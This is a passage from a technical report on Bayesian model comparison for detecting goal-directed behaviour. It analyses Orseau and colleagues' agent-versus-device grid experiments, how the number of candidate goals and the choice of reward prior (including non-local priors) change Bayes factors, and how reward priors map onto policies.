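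For 15 out of 20, this gives $13.7/\sqrt{20} \approx 3.06$, and for 1,050 out of 2,000 it gives 0.27. An ordinary normal prior with $\tau = 2$ gives 2.97 and 0.27. The results agree because, near $d = 0$, a single choice measures the reward difference with a standard error of 2, and dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ amounts to using a prior that carries about as much information as one observation. The test therefore still depends on an assumption about reward size, but the cake prior sets it by convention instead of by the observer's judgement of $\tau$. Under this convention, a typical goal would lead the system to take the better action about 88% of the time, which may be a sensible default for a repeated choice.

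The method is also limited for richer reward functions, because it shapes the prior with the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine each combination of parameters and must have full rank. Softmax behaviour leaves some combinations of rewards completely undetermined, as in the corridor, which had ten reward numbers but only five policy numbers. An observer would first have to reduce the reward function to the combinations that affect choices. The approximation behind the $\sqrt{n}$ rule also fails for perfectly consistent records, because the best-fitting difference between the two actions is infinite.

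## How the number of candidate goals changes the verdict

Each candidate goal that a system is not pursuing reduces the prior weight on the one it is pursuing. Orseau and colleagues, who worked out the test for goals in detail, used only four candidate goals. They published enough of their scores for us to calculate how a longer list would have changed their results.

### Scoring agents against devices

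Orseau and colleagues wanted to formalize the choice between explaining a system by its goals and explaining it mechanically. In their informal examples, a falling stone is easier to describe with physics, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo only maps positions to moves, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is a much shorter description than the huge list of numbers a mechanical one would need.

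The method had two forerunners. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) modelled how people infer goals by assuming that others plan approximately rationally. Caspar Oesterheld combined the intentional stance with Bayes' theorem in 2016, but *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) notes that this work did not consider specific models of behaviour.

The experiments take place in a small grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenters steer a triangle through the grid, one cell at a time, and the calculation compares two explanations of its path. The triangle is either an "agent" trying to reach one of the balloons, each with a prior weight of one quarter, or a "device" following a reactive rule that depends only on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move.

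The agent makes mistakes in the ε-greedy way, with one change from the earlier definition: ε is now the total probability of choosing an action that is not among the best. Instead of fixing ε, Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. If the record has $T$ moves, $T^+$ of them best moves for a goal $u$, and $m_t$ actions tie for best at step $t$, the average is

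$$P(D \mid u) = \left(\prod_{\text{best moves}} \frac{1}{m_t}\right)\left(\prod_{\text{other moves}} \frac{1}{4-m_t}\right)\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}$$

After $s$ best moves out of $t$, the next move is a best one with probability $(s+1)/(t+2)$, a rule that estimates the error rate from the earlier moves. A system that makes 20 moves, each the single best one for the goal, therefore gets a likelihood of 1/21.

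Averaging over every ε can make a system that consistently avoids a target count as pursuing it. When one action of four is best, any ε above 0.75 describes a system that picks the best action less often than random choice would. Because the average includes these values, twenty moves that are never the best one for the target get an averaged likelihood about 15 times higher than under random choice.

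A device has 24 possible contexts (six kinds of cell times four last moves), which allows $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. The device model gives each context its own unknown probabilities for the four actions and averages over them uniformly. If the system takes action $i$ in context $c$ on $T_{c,i}$ occasions out of $T_c$, the result is

$$P(D \mid \text{device}) = \prod_c \frac{3!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}$$

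The table gives the negative log likelihood of each path, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and the difference between two of them is the logarithm of a Bayes factor. The odds in the last column were calculated for this report from the published scores.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
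| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turning at walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Changing goals, one fixed goal assumed | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 trillion to 1 for a device |
| Changing goals, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
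| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

Most of these results match intuition. The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it is stronger evidence for a goal than the direct route, because it is longer and the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. Random moves get high scores under both explanations, but the calculation still gives a device a posterior probability of 0.92 because it allows no third explanation.

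The verdict also depends heavily on what counts as a goal. In the path with a change of goal, the triangle first seems to head for one balloon and then turns towards the green one. Baker and colleagues had found that people often change goals on the way, so the 2018 study added a prior over sequences of goals in which the chance of switching at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$. This prior lowers the agent's score by nearly 62, more than any realistic increase in the number of goals would, and reverses the result.

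The model also makes a restrictive assumption about errors, because an ε-greedy agent knows the map and slips only at random. An average chess player facing a grandmaster is obviously trying to win, but their mistakes come from limited foresight and false beliefs, so they follow patterns that the model doesn't describe. One later response is to judge a system relative to its abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 measure by Everitt and colleagues that does this and separates goal-directedness from performance in language models.

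### The price of a longer list

Orseau and colleagues chose the four goals by hand. An observer who didn't know that balloons were the things to look for would have had to include many more candidates. With $N$ equally weighted goals, the agent's marginal likelihood is the sum of the goals' likelihoods divided by $N$. If the added goals predict the path so badly that they contribute almost nothing to the sum, going from four goals to $N$ raises the agent's negative log likelihood by $\ln(N/4)$. The agent loses its lead once

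$$N = 4\,e^{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is its lead over the device with four goals. For the direct path, $\Delta = 18.16 - 11.31 = 6.85$, and the result reverses at about 3,800 goals. For the slow path, $\Delta$ is 11.49 and the reversal comes at about 390,000. (These thresholds and the other calculations in the rest of this section are original.)

A list of 3,800 goals is not unreasonably long. A 62-by-62 grid gives more than that if each cell is a possible target, and just 12 cells do if any combination of them can be desirable.

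When the path includes a change of goal, the prior probability of a goal enters twice, once at the start and once at the switch. Each factor subtracts $\ln N$ from the log evidence, so lengthening the list from 4 goals to $N$ lowers it by about $2\ln(N/4)$. The agent's lead of 34.18 then disappears at roughly 100 million goals. If the penalty applied only once, it would take about 3,000 trillion. An observer who allows frequent changes of goal therefore needs a shorter list, or a longer record, to get equally strong evidence.

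Shortening the list of candidate goals has little effect on the paths that favour a device. If the observer had known in advance which balloon to consider, the agent's score would have improved by at most $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. This is less than the agent's deficit on each of these paths, which is 2.47 on the random path, 19.47 on the circling path and 25.46 on the wall-following path.

As in the corridor, the verdict depends on how much weight the prior gives to the goal that fits the path. If the observer gives the magenta balloon a weight of 10% and divides the rest among a million other targets, the direct path still favours an agent by about 380 to 1. Random behaviour becomes the better explanation only if the magenta balloon's weight is below about 1 in 3,800 and no other goal predicts the path well.

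### Goals that share a route

That last condition often fails, since many targets can require the same moves. Between steps 3 and 19 of the path with a change of goal, the triangle seemed to be heading for one of the balloons other than the magenta one, and the calculation did not identify which, even after the triangle entered a corridor. Adding a hundred targets at the far end of the corridor would not have lowered the Bayes factor for goal-directed behaviour over those steps, because they all predict the same moves.

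If one in every hundred targets on a long list predicts the direct path as well as the magenta balloon does, the odds for an agent fall from 940 to 1 to about 38 to 1. They stay there even if the list grows to a billion targets, because they depend on the fraction of the prior on targets that fit the path, and adding targets in the same proportions leaves this fraction unchanged.

A target near the path is not always enough. If a system moves right 20 times, each target can be compared with one straight ahead, for which moving right is the only best move at every step.

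- A target for which one of the 20 moves is a mistake, perhaps because the system has overshot it, scores one sixtieth as well. With two mistakes it scores about 1/1,700 as well.
- A target far ahead and to one side, for which moving right always ties with moving up, scores about a millionth as well, because an agent indifferent between the two would hardly ever pick right 20 times running.

The targets that reduce the penalty are mainly those further along the observed route. They are most common when the record stops before the system reaches a destination. A complete record that ends at a particular spot rules out more of them, so the penalty is closer to the full $\ln N$.

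For the devices too, the penalty depends on more than the number of candidates. There are 280 trillion deterministic rules, so a penalty based on their number alone would be $\ln 4^{24} \approx 33$, yet the whole circling path has a score of only 18.01. Rules that agree on every context the system has visited predict the path equally well. For example, what a rule specifies for a green balloon makes no difference until the system meets one. If the system visits four contexts and always takes the same action in each, 1 rule in 256 fits, which adds only $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$ to the score. The rest of the score comes mostly from uncertainty about how reliably the device follows its rule.

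### Random choice or a reactive rule as the rival

The random-policy hypothesis is not one of the explanations in the study, but its score is easy to add. With four actions, every step costs $\ln 4$. Three of the paths have a stated length:

| Path | Agent | Device | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 37.48 | 18.01 | 34.66 |
| Slow route, 66 steps | 72.04 | 83.53 | 91.50 |
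| Random moves, 100 steps | 144.11 | 141.64 | 138.63 |

A different explanation has the most support in each case. For the random moves, the random policy beats both of the study's explanations, as it should. If all three start with equal prior probability, the random policy ends with about 95%, the device with under 5% and the agent with 0.4%. The agent and the device each include something close to random choice, but they also spread their prior probability over many other ways to behave, which leaves less for random choice. The published counts for this path cover only 99 moves, and using them makes the random policy's lead even larger.

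On the slow route, the number of candidate goals needed to overturn the verdict for a goal-directed agent depends on the rival hypothesis. With four goals, the agent hypothesis beats the random policy by about 280 million to 1, and it would take more than a billion poorly fitting goals to erase that lead. Against a device that follows reactive rules, the agent hypothesis loses at 390,000 goals. Between those two numbers, the same behaviour is evidence of a goal when the rival is randomness, but evidence of a device when the rival is reactive rules.

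The system that moves right 20 times shows why. Suppose the moves take it through open space, exactly one goal on the list lies straight ahead, and moving right is never a best move for the others. With $N$ goals, the agent's marginal likelihood is $1/(21N)$. The device sees the same context each time and always takes the same action, so its marginal likelihood is $6/(21 \times 22 \times 23) = 1/1{,}771$. Random choice gives $1/4^{20}$. The Bayes factors for a goal are then:

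| Candidate goals | Against random choice | Against reactive rules |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 billion | 21 |
| 100 | 520 million | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 52 million | 0.084 |
| 1,000,000 | 52,000 | 0.000084 |

With 1,000 candidate goals, the path favours a goal over randomness by 52 million to 1, and a reactive rule over a goal by 12 to 1. A large Bayes factor against randomness shows that the behaviour has a regular pattern, but that pattern may be as simple as going straight ahead, so the observer still has to compare the goal with that simpler explanation.

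The amount of extra data needed to offset a longer list of goals depends heavily on the alternative explanation. Against random choice, each further step to the right multiplies the Bayes factor by nearly 4, so five extra steps make up for a list a thousand times longer. Against reactive rules, the Bayes factor after $T$ steps to the right is $(T+2)(T+3)/6N$, where $N$ is the number of candidate goals. With 1,000 goals, it doesn't pass 1 until the system has moved right about 75 times. By then both explanations predict further steps to the right almost perfectly, and the goal-directed one gains only because it has one unknown error rate, while the reactive one has separate unknown probabilities for four actions.

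A path would give better evidence if the same context called for different moves in different places. For instance, a system that meets a wall while moving right might go up in one place and down in another, each time because that is the shorter way to the same balloon. The context is the same both times, so the reactive rule cannot predict the difference, but the goal of reaching the balloon can. An experimenter who wants to distinguish a goal from a habit should therefore add turns of this kind, not just record more steps.

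The result also depends on what information the rival can use. Suppose its context is the system's exact position instead of the cell in front. If the system never visits the same position twice, every step is a new context, in which each action has a probability of one quarter. The rival then predicts exactly as well as random choice, even though it contains a rule that reproduces the entire path. The reactive rules predict better because under them the system responds in the same way to similar surroundings wherever it is.

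That assumption also complicates the link to Dennett. Orseau and colleagues present devices as a version of his physical stance, which predicts behaviour from physics, and they leave out his design stance, which predicts it from how a system is designed to work. But the rule "turn right at a wall" doesn't involve forces or materials and is arguably closer to the design stance.

At the other extreme, the rival device explanation could include every computable input-output rule, with more weight on shorter programs, an option that Orseau and colleagues also discuss. Some of these programs contain a planner and a goal, so the device explanation then includes the agents it is meant to be tested against. If adding the planner takes $c$ extra bits, some device program reproduces any given agent's behaviour with only those $c$ bits added to its length, so the Bayes factor for an agent can never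 exceed about $2^c$, however long the record.

Xu and Rivera use random policies as a rough approximation of the device mixture and call the original definition more elegant. They also warn that uniformly random policies are a very poor baseline for highly coherent behaviour. A classifier can tell the two apart so easily that its probabilities cluster near 0 or 1, where small errors cause huge errors in the estimated Bayes factor. Their remedy is to insert intermediate hypotheses and multiply the ratios. If $B$ lies between a goal-directed hypothesis $A$ and the random policy $C$,

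$$\frac{P(\pi \mid A)}{P(\pi \mid C)} = \frac{P(\pi \mid A)}{P(\pi \mid B)} \times \frac{P(\pi \mid B)}{P(\pi \mid C)}$$

One candidate for $B$ assigns a random value to every state, draws a reward function consistent with those values and takes an optimal policy for it. This makes the ratio easier to estimate, but the final comparison is still with random choice. For the system moving right, an accurate estimate with 1,000 goals would still be 52 million, and that ratio would not rule out a habit of going straight.

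### A separate goal for every behaviour

The list of goals could grow until it contained one for every possible behaviour, since unrestricted rewards can make any deterministic policy optimal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that if an observer may also choose the system's beliefs, any deterministic policy can be the only optimal one. For example, the system might believe that its first departure from the policy would make success impossible. The paper names the 2018 study, which Simon McGregor also worked on, as an approach this result challenges, because optimal behaviour has no special features that would let an observer recognise an agent.

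A list with a separate goal for every possible record makes the Bayes factor uninformative. There are $4^T$ possible records of $T$ moves. If all the goals have equal weight and the system makes no mistakes, the reward-driven hypothesis gives each record a probability of $1/4^T$. Random choice gives the same probability, so the Bayes factor is 1 whatever the system does. In the earlier examples, adding goals that predicted badly drove the factor towards 0, but here each added goal fits a different possible record perfectly, so the two hypotheses end up making the same predictions.

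Unequal weights avoid this result because they let the observer expect some behaviours more than others. McGregor and colleagues suspect that a belief such as "I must act exactly as I do or fail" would rarely help to explain a real system, but their framework does not yet have a way to rank one attribution above another. They suggest that the ranking might be based on limits on a system's memory or other resources.

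They also treat mechanical and goal-based descriptions as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, not as competing hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues partly anticipated this in 2018 when they wrote that every physical system can be described either way, and called their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. On that reading, the odds of 940 to 1 for the direct path measure how much better assuming four equally likely target balloons predicts the path than assuming one particular family of reactive rules. An observer who considered 10,000 equally likely targets, only one of which fit the same moves, would get odds of about 2.6 to 1 in favour of a device.

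## Why nearly constant rewards blur the comparison

Most reward priors give some weight to rewards that hardly differ between actions. A system pursuing such a reward behaves almost exactly like one choosing at random, so part of the goal-directed hypothesis predicts nearly the same behaviour as the random hypothesis. This overlap limits how strongly any record of behaviour can count against a goal, and means that an observer needs far more data to establish randomness than to establish a goal. Figures below without a named source are original calculations.

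### Goals that predict random choice

Softmax choice is random when the reward is 0 everywhere or when $\beta = 0$, and ε-greedy choice is random when $\varepsilon = 1$. The random-policy hypothesis is therefore a special case of the reward-driven one.

Constant rewards are a known problem for researchers who infer rewards from behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who can freely design the environments a system acts in needs only a few of them to work out its reward, up to the choice of units and zero point. But no series of experiments can rule out a constant reward, because every policy is optimal for it. A system with a constant reward may also happen to act exactly like one with a definite goal, so a method that always recognised constant rewards would have to mistake some real goals for constant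 rewards.

Amin and Singh therefore don't require a method to identify the reward when it is constant. This is reasonable if we already assume the system has a goal and want to know which one. But we can't exclude constant rewards when we test for goals, because we are trying to find out whether the system has any preference at all.

Without a bonus for randomness, a system with a constant reward is indifferent between actions, so any behaviour is optimal. To compute a Bayes factor, the observer needs a probability for every action, and so has to specify how an indifferent system chooses. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that receive the kind of bonus for randomness that Cao and colleagues use. The bonus leaves only one optimal policy for each reward, so a constant reward no longer explains every behaviour. With the standard entropy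 bonus and the same number of actions in every state, the optimal policy under a constant reward is to choose uniformly at random. This solves a problem for reward inference, but it means the test can't distinguish a constant reward from the rival hypothesis of random behaviour.

Nearly constant rewards cause the same trouble under softmax choice, where a small difference in value produces a small difference in behaviour. Under ε-greedy choice the size of the difference in value doesn't matter, so with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ a record of 20 choices, ten of each action, favours randomness by about 27,000 to 1. The two hypotheses overlap again if the observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$. With equal weight on all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, the same record favours randomness by only 3.7 to 1, because values near 1 make that record almost as probable as random choice does.

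*Measuring Goal-Directedness* illustrates how quickly a goal becomes hard to detect as choices get noisier. The paper's score for a policy pursuing a known reward falls from 2.4 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to 0.20 at 0.5 and 0.003 at 0.7.

### A floor under the Bayes factor

The overlap puts a lower limit on the Bayes factor. Let $A$ be the set of rewards that make the record at least $1-\delta$ times as likely as random choice does, and let $m$ be the prior weight on $A$. The rest of the prior can't contribute less than zero, so

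$$P(D \mid \text{reward-driven}) \;\ge\; \int_A P(D \mid R)\,p(R)\,dR \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,m\,P(D \mid \text{random})$$

Dividing by the last factor shows that the Bayes factor is at least $(1-\delta)m$.

The simplest case is a prior that puts 10% of its weight on an exactly constant reward. Every record is as probable under that reward as under random choice, so $\delta = 0$ and the Bayes factor can never fall below 0.1. Even if the system is random and the observer watches it for years, the odds for randomness will never exceed 10 to 1.

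A continuous prior gives no weight to any single reward, but it does give weight to nearly constant rewards. Suppose that under some reward, the values of two actions in the same state never differ by more than $g$. With $k$ actions, softmax choice then gives every action a probability of at least $e^{-\beta g}/k$, so the likelihood of any record of $n$ choices is at least $e^{-n\beta g}$ times its likelihood under random choice. The Bayes factor for goal-directed over random behaviour is therefore at least $e^{-n\beta g}$ times the prior weight on rewards with gaps no larger than $g$. This lower bound falls as the record grows, because smaller gaps become detectable, but it stays above zero as long as the prior gives weight to small gaps.

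In the two-action model, where $d$ is the reward difference and has a normal prior of width $\tau$, it is possible to find the exact minimum. For a given number of choices, the Bayes factor is lowest when the system takes each action equally often. It then equals the prior average of $1/\cosh^n(d/2)$, which is close to

$$BF \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n\tau^2/4}}$$

With $\tau = 1$ and 20 choices, the minimum Bayes factor is 0.41, so no record of that length can favour random choice by more than 2.4 to 1. On Kass and Raftery's scale, that is barely worth mentioning. Narrower priors keep rewards closer to constant, which further weakens the possible evidence for random choice. At $\tau = 0.1$, even 200 evenly split choices favour it by only 1.2 to 1.

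### Slow evidence for randomness

The next table compares evenly split records with records in which the system takes one action three times as often as the other. The prior width is 1.

| Choices | Bayes factor, even split | Bayes factor, 75% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.41 | 3.77 |
| 200 | 0.14 | $2 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 2,000 | 0.045 | about $10^{112}$ |

Making an evenly split record a hundred times longer raises the odds for randomness from 2.4 to 1 to about 22 to 1, while the evidence for a goal grows exponentially with the number of choices. If the system favours one action by 75% to 25%, 36 choices are enough for strong evidence of a goal (more than 20 to 1) and 52 for very strong evidence (more than 150 to 1). Evenly split records need about 1,600 and 90,000 choices to reach the same levels for randomness. An even split is also the best case for randomness, and random choice rarely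 produces one exactly. A more typical record of 200 random choices, split 105 to 95, gives 5.6 to 1, compared with 7.1 to 1 for an even split.

Johnson and Rossell (2010), in *On the use of non-local prior densities in Bayesian hypothesis tests*, identified this imbalance as a general weakness of Bayesian tests. They call a prior "local" if it gives appreciable weight to parameter values consistent with the null hypothesis, as most common priors do. They concluded that tests with local priors often can't provide strong evidence for a true null hypothesis, even with fairly large samples. Pramanik and Johnson (2022), in *Efficient Alternatives for Bayesian Hypothesis Tests in Psychology*, find this ironic, because the ability to support a null hypothesis is one of the main attractions of Bayesian testing. *Bayesian designs of phase II oncology trials to select maximum effective dose* notes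 a practical consequence in medicine, which is that a trial designed with local priors can't stop early on the grounds that a treatment doesn't work.

Under the reward-driven hypothesis, 200 evenly split choices raise the weight on differences with $|d| < 0.3$ from 24% to about 97%. A system with $|d| = 0.3$ takes its preferred action only 57% of the time. Starting from even odds, this hypothesis keeps a posterior probability of 12%, but almost all of that belongs to systems with next to no goal. Reporting "a 12% chance that the system has a goal" would therefore mislead anyone who takes "goal" to mean something that visibly shapes behaviour.

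*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* describes a simulation in which randomness and weak preferences are similarly confused. Five models each generate records of 1,000 choices between two slot machines. One model responds at random, and others learn from their winnings and choose by softmax. The best-fitting model for each record is then chosen using a common approximation to the marginal likelihood. The random model always fits its own records best. But when it fits a record best, there is only a 54% chance that it generated that record, because it also fits some of the other models' records best. Adding 1 to every softmax parameter, so that no learner can be nearly random, makes the models much easier to tell apart.

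### More states reduce the overlap

The calculations so far involve only one reward difference. Suppose instead that a system makes two-way choices in $D$ different states, with an independent difference $d_i$ in each. To mimic random choice, a reward must then have all $D$ differences close to zero. If the system visits each state $n$ times and always splits its choices evenly, the Bayes factors for the states multiply:

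$$BF \approx \left(1+\frac{n\tau^2}{4}\right)^{-D/2}$$

For large $n$ this falls like $n^{-D/2}$. In *Bayes Factors Based on Test Statistics and Non-Local Moment Prior Densities*, Datta, Shudde and Johnson (2023) report the corresponding rate for standard tests of several parameters at once.

The effect is large even in small environments. With $\tau = 1$, 200 evenly split choices in a single state give odds of about 7 to 1 for randomness. Spreading the same 200 choices over ten states, with 20 in each, raises the odds to about 7,100 to 1. Evidence for randomness is therefore weak mainly in very small environments, or where a few numbers determine the whole reward function, as in the four-balloon grid.

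The advantage of extra states also depends on the differences being independent. Most of that advantage disappears if $\beta$ is unknown, because a value near zero makes choices nearly random in every state at once. Replacing a fixed $\beta$ of 1 with an exponential prior with mean 1 reduces the odds for the ten-state record from 7,100:1 to about 6:1. The Bayes factor then falls only like $n^{-1/2}$ however many states there are, the same rate as for one state. An observer who adds this uncertainty as a precaution may not notice that it makes strong evidence for randomness almost impossible to obtain.

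A spike at zero also limits the benefit of extra states, by an amount that depends on whether the spike applies to each difference separately or to all of them at once. If each of the ten differences independently has a 10% chance of being exactly zero, the probability that all ten are zero is one in ten billion, and the resulting floor on the Bayes factor is negligible. If the prior instead puts 10% of its weight on the reward function being constant everywhere, the floor stays at 0.1 for any number of states.

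Exactly optimal choice avoids the problem of nearly constant rewards, because even the smallest difference in reward fully determines behaviour. Xu and Rivera define one of their sampling procedures with near-optimal policies, so the result depends on what "near" means. If it means losing no more than a fixed amount of reward, then every policy is near-optimal for a small enough reward function, and near-optimal policies again overlap with random ones. If it means losing no more than a fixed share of the gap between the best and worst policies, the criterion is equally strict for small and large rewards.

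### Priors that vanish at zero

The main remedy in the statistical literature is the one Johnson and Rossell proposed, a "non-local" prior whose density falls to zero at the null hypothesis. A simple version for the two-action model multiplies the normal density by $d^2$:

$$p(d) = \frac{d^2}{\tau^2}\,N(d;\,0,\tau^2)$$

With $\tau = 1$, this density has two peaks, at $d = \pm 1.41$. A system at either peak takes its preferred action about 80% of the time. The prior still allows weak preferences, but it puts less than 1% of its probability on $|d| < 0.3$, compared with 24% under the normal prior.

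The extra factor of $d^2/\tau^2$ changes the Bayes factor in a simple way:

$$BF_{\text{non-local}} = BF_{\text{normal}} \times \frac{E[d^2 \mid D]}{\tau^2}$$

Here $E[d^2 \mid D]$ is the posterior mean of $d^2$ under the normal prior. After 200 evenly split choices with $\tau = 1$, this mean is about 1/51, so the odds for randomness rise from about 7:1 to about 360:1. For 20 choices they rise from 2.4:1 to 14:1, and for 2,000 from 22:1 to about 11,000:1. Datta and colleagues also give formulas for higher powers of $d$. Using $d^4$ in place of $d^2$ would give odds of about 18,000:1 after 200 choices.

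Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *On Bayes factor functions*, study inverse-moment priors, which vanish faster than any power of $d$ as $d$ approaches zero. They prove that under a true null hypothesis, the Bayes factor shrinks exponentially in $\sqrt{n}$. In the two-action model, a prior proportional to $e^{-2/d^2}/d^2$ peaks in the same places as the $d^2$ prior and gives an even split a Bayes factor of roughly $e^{-\sqrt{n}}$. An even split of 200 choices therefore favours randomness by about 1.3 million to 1.

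These priors do little or nothing to weaken the evidence for strong goals, but they do weaken it for weak goals. When the system splits 200 choices 150 to 50, the $d^2$ prior gives a Bayes factor of $2.4 \times 10^{10}$, slightly more than the normal prior's $2 \times 10^{10}$. For a split of 120 to 80, the Bayes factor is 7.4 under the normal prior, which is positive evidence for a goal, but 1.3 under the $d^2$ prior. Under the inverse-moment prior, it favours randomness by about 18 to 1, even though a significance test would reject random choice with a p-value of about 0.005.

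Error rates show the same trade-off. Suppose that after 200 choices, an observer calls the behaviour goal-directed if the Bayes factor is above 3 and random if it is below 1/20.

| Outcome after 200 choices | Normal prior | $d^2$ prior |
|---|---|---|
| Random system declared goal-directed | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Random system declared random | 0% | 92% |
| System with a 60% preference declared goal-directed | 64% | 41% |
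| System with a 60% preference declared random | 0% | 14% |

The $d^2$ prior lets us recognise a random system, but it can also lead us to dismiss a real preference on what looks like strong evidence.

Salomond (2013), in *Testing un-separated hypotheses by estimating a distance*, found this loss in simulations of a normal mean. The true mean moved closer to zero as the sample grew, but slowly enough to remain detectable in principle. Tests with an ordinary normal prior detected the larger of two such means, while tests with a non-local prior tended to favour zero. The formulas for the two-action model suggest why. In a long record, the Bayes factor favours the alternative once $z^2$ exceeds roughly $\ln n$ under the normal prior, but roughly $3\ln n$ under the $d^2$ prior. For the larger of Salomond's means, $z^2$ was typically about $2\ln n$, between the two thresholds.

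The imbalance that motivates non-local priors disappears when posterior probabilities are averaged over all the goals in the prior. Datta and colleagues use a recent result by Wagenmakers and Grasman, which shows that for any two hypotheses with even prior odds, the average posterior probability of the first when it is true equals that of the second when the second is true. For 200 choices and a normal prior with $\tau = 1$, both averages are about 80%. For a random system, the posterior probability of randomness can never exceed 88%. Systems with goals drawn from the prior mostly get a probability close to 100% for having a goal, but those with weak goals pull the average down. A local prior therefore doesn't favour goals overall, although it allows much more confidence in a strong goal than in randomness.

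Under the $d^2$ prior, both averages rise to about 98%. Datta and colleagues also find clearly higher averages for non-local priors in t-tests when the priors are fairly wide. With narrow priors, every type they tried gave unconvincing support to the true hypothesis. But this comparison tests each prior on effects drawn from that same prior. The $d^2$ prior does well partly because it generates few weak goals, and its advantage would shrink or reverse among systems whose real preferences are mostly weak.

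### Setting a minimum goal strength

An observer can instead decide how strong a preference has to be before it counts as a goal, and give no weight to anything weaker. In a medical example from *Uniformly Most Powerful Bayesian Tests* (Johnson, 2013), a standard treatment succeeds in 25% of patients, and researchers test whether adding a drug raises this to 40%. If 7 of 30 patients respond, the data favour "no improvement" by 6.3 to 1. Thirty patients are enough for this because the 40% alternative excludes improvements too small to distinguish from none.

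Suppose a system in the two-action model has a goal only if it takes its preferred action at least 60% of the time, which means $|d|$ is at least 0.41. The observer removes smaller differences from the normal prior and rescales the rest. The table gives the Bayes factors for a goal after 200 choices, with $\tau = 1$.

| Split | Normal prior | $d^2$ prior | 60% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 100 | 0.14 | 0.0028 | 0.0008 |
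| 115 to 85 | 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 120 to 80 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| 150 to 50 | $2.0 \times 10^{10}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{10}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{10}$ |

When the split is even, the minimum gives evidence of about 1,200 to 1 for randomness, which is stronger than the $d^2$ prior gives. At a split of 120 to 80, it keeps most of the evidence for a goal because it leaves the density just above the threshold intact, whereas the $d^2$ prior reduces it.

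Reward inference has similar ways to avoid constant rewards. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes the set of all rewards that make an expert's behaviour nearly optimal. This set always includes the zero reward, which can't distinguish the expert from anyone else. One remedy is to choose the reward under which the expert outperforms a uniformly random policy by the widest margin. This helps to find a useful reward, but it doesn't work for a Bayes factor because it chooses the reward after seeing the behaviour. The other remedy, which can be turned into a prior, applies when people compare two courses of action. It requires the preferred one to be better by at least a fixed amount, which excludes rewards that treat the two as equal.

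Setting a minimum strength for goals doesn't settle how to treat preferences that are real but too weak to count. If the rival hypothesis remains exact randomness, a system with a 55% preference fits neither description, and the Bayes factor only measures which one fits less badly. Salomond instead separates the two hypotheses at a threshold distance from the null. For goals, the rival hypothesis would then be "no preference, or one too weak to matter". With the normal prior on both sides of the 60% threshold, a split of 120 to 80 favours this broader rival by about 2.4 to 1, although it favours a goal over exact randomness by 5.2 to 1. In Salomond's simulations, the threshold method detected small effects that the non-local prior missed, but its false alarm rate fell more slowly as the sample grew.

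The odds depend heavily on the threshold. After 200 evenly split choices, lowering the minimum from 60% to 55% reduces the odds for randomness from about 1,200:1 to 39:1. Still, an observer can discuss the threshold without knowing the units of reward, because it refers to how often the system would take its preferred action.

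## What independent uniform rewards assume about behaviour

A threshold such as "at least 60% of the time" is easy to discuss because it describes behaviour instead of reward. An observer can also express a whole reward prior in terms of behaviour, by working out how probable it makes each policy. A prior that gives every reward function equal weight can give policies unequal weight, and in simple environments it gives less weight to policies that head for an isolated goal.

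### From rewards to policies

Suppose a goal-directed system always acts optimally for its reward, and the observer draws that reward from a prior $p(R)$. Each deterministic policy $\pi$ is optimal for some region of reward functions, and the prior weight of that region is the probability that the system follows $\pi$:

$$P(\pi \mid \text{reward-driven}) = \int_{\{R \,:\, \pi \text{ is optimal for } R\}} p(R)\, dR$$

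Under a uniform prior, this is the region's share of the total volume. Exact ties between policies usually take up no volume. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a closely related quantity, the "optimality probability" of an action, to study what optimal behaviour tends to look like when nobody knows the goal.

If there are $|\Pi|$ deterministic policies, the random-policy hypothesis gives each one a probability of $1/|\Pi|$. The Bayes factor for a policy is therefore

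$$BF(\pi) = |\Pi| \times P(\pi \mid \text{reward-driven})$$

The probabilities of all the policies add up to 1, so their Bayes factors average exactly 1. A prior can make one policy look goal-directed only by making others look random. High Bayes factors must also be rare, since at most one policy in 20 can have a Bayes factor of 20 or more.

Here, a random system has a randomly chosen deterministic policy, which means it picks an action for each state once and then sticks to it. In the earlier two-action example, the random system made a fresh choice every time, so 20 identical choices were overwhelming evidence of a goal. A system with a random deterministic policy is as consistent as one with a goal, so repeating a choice in the same state is no evidence either way. All the evidence comes from how the choices in different states fit together.

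### A tree with three outcomes

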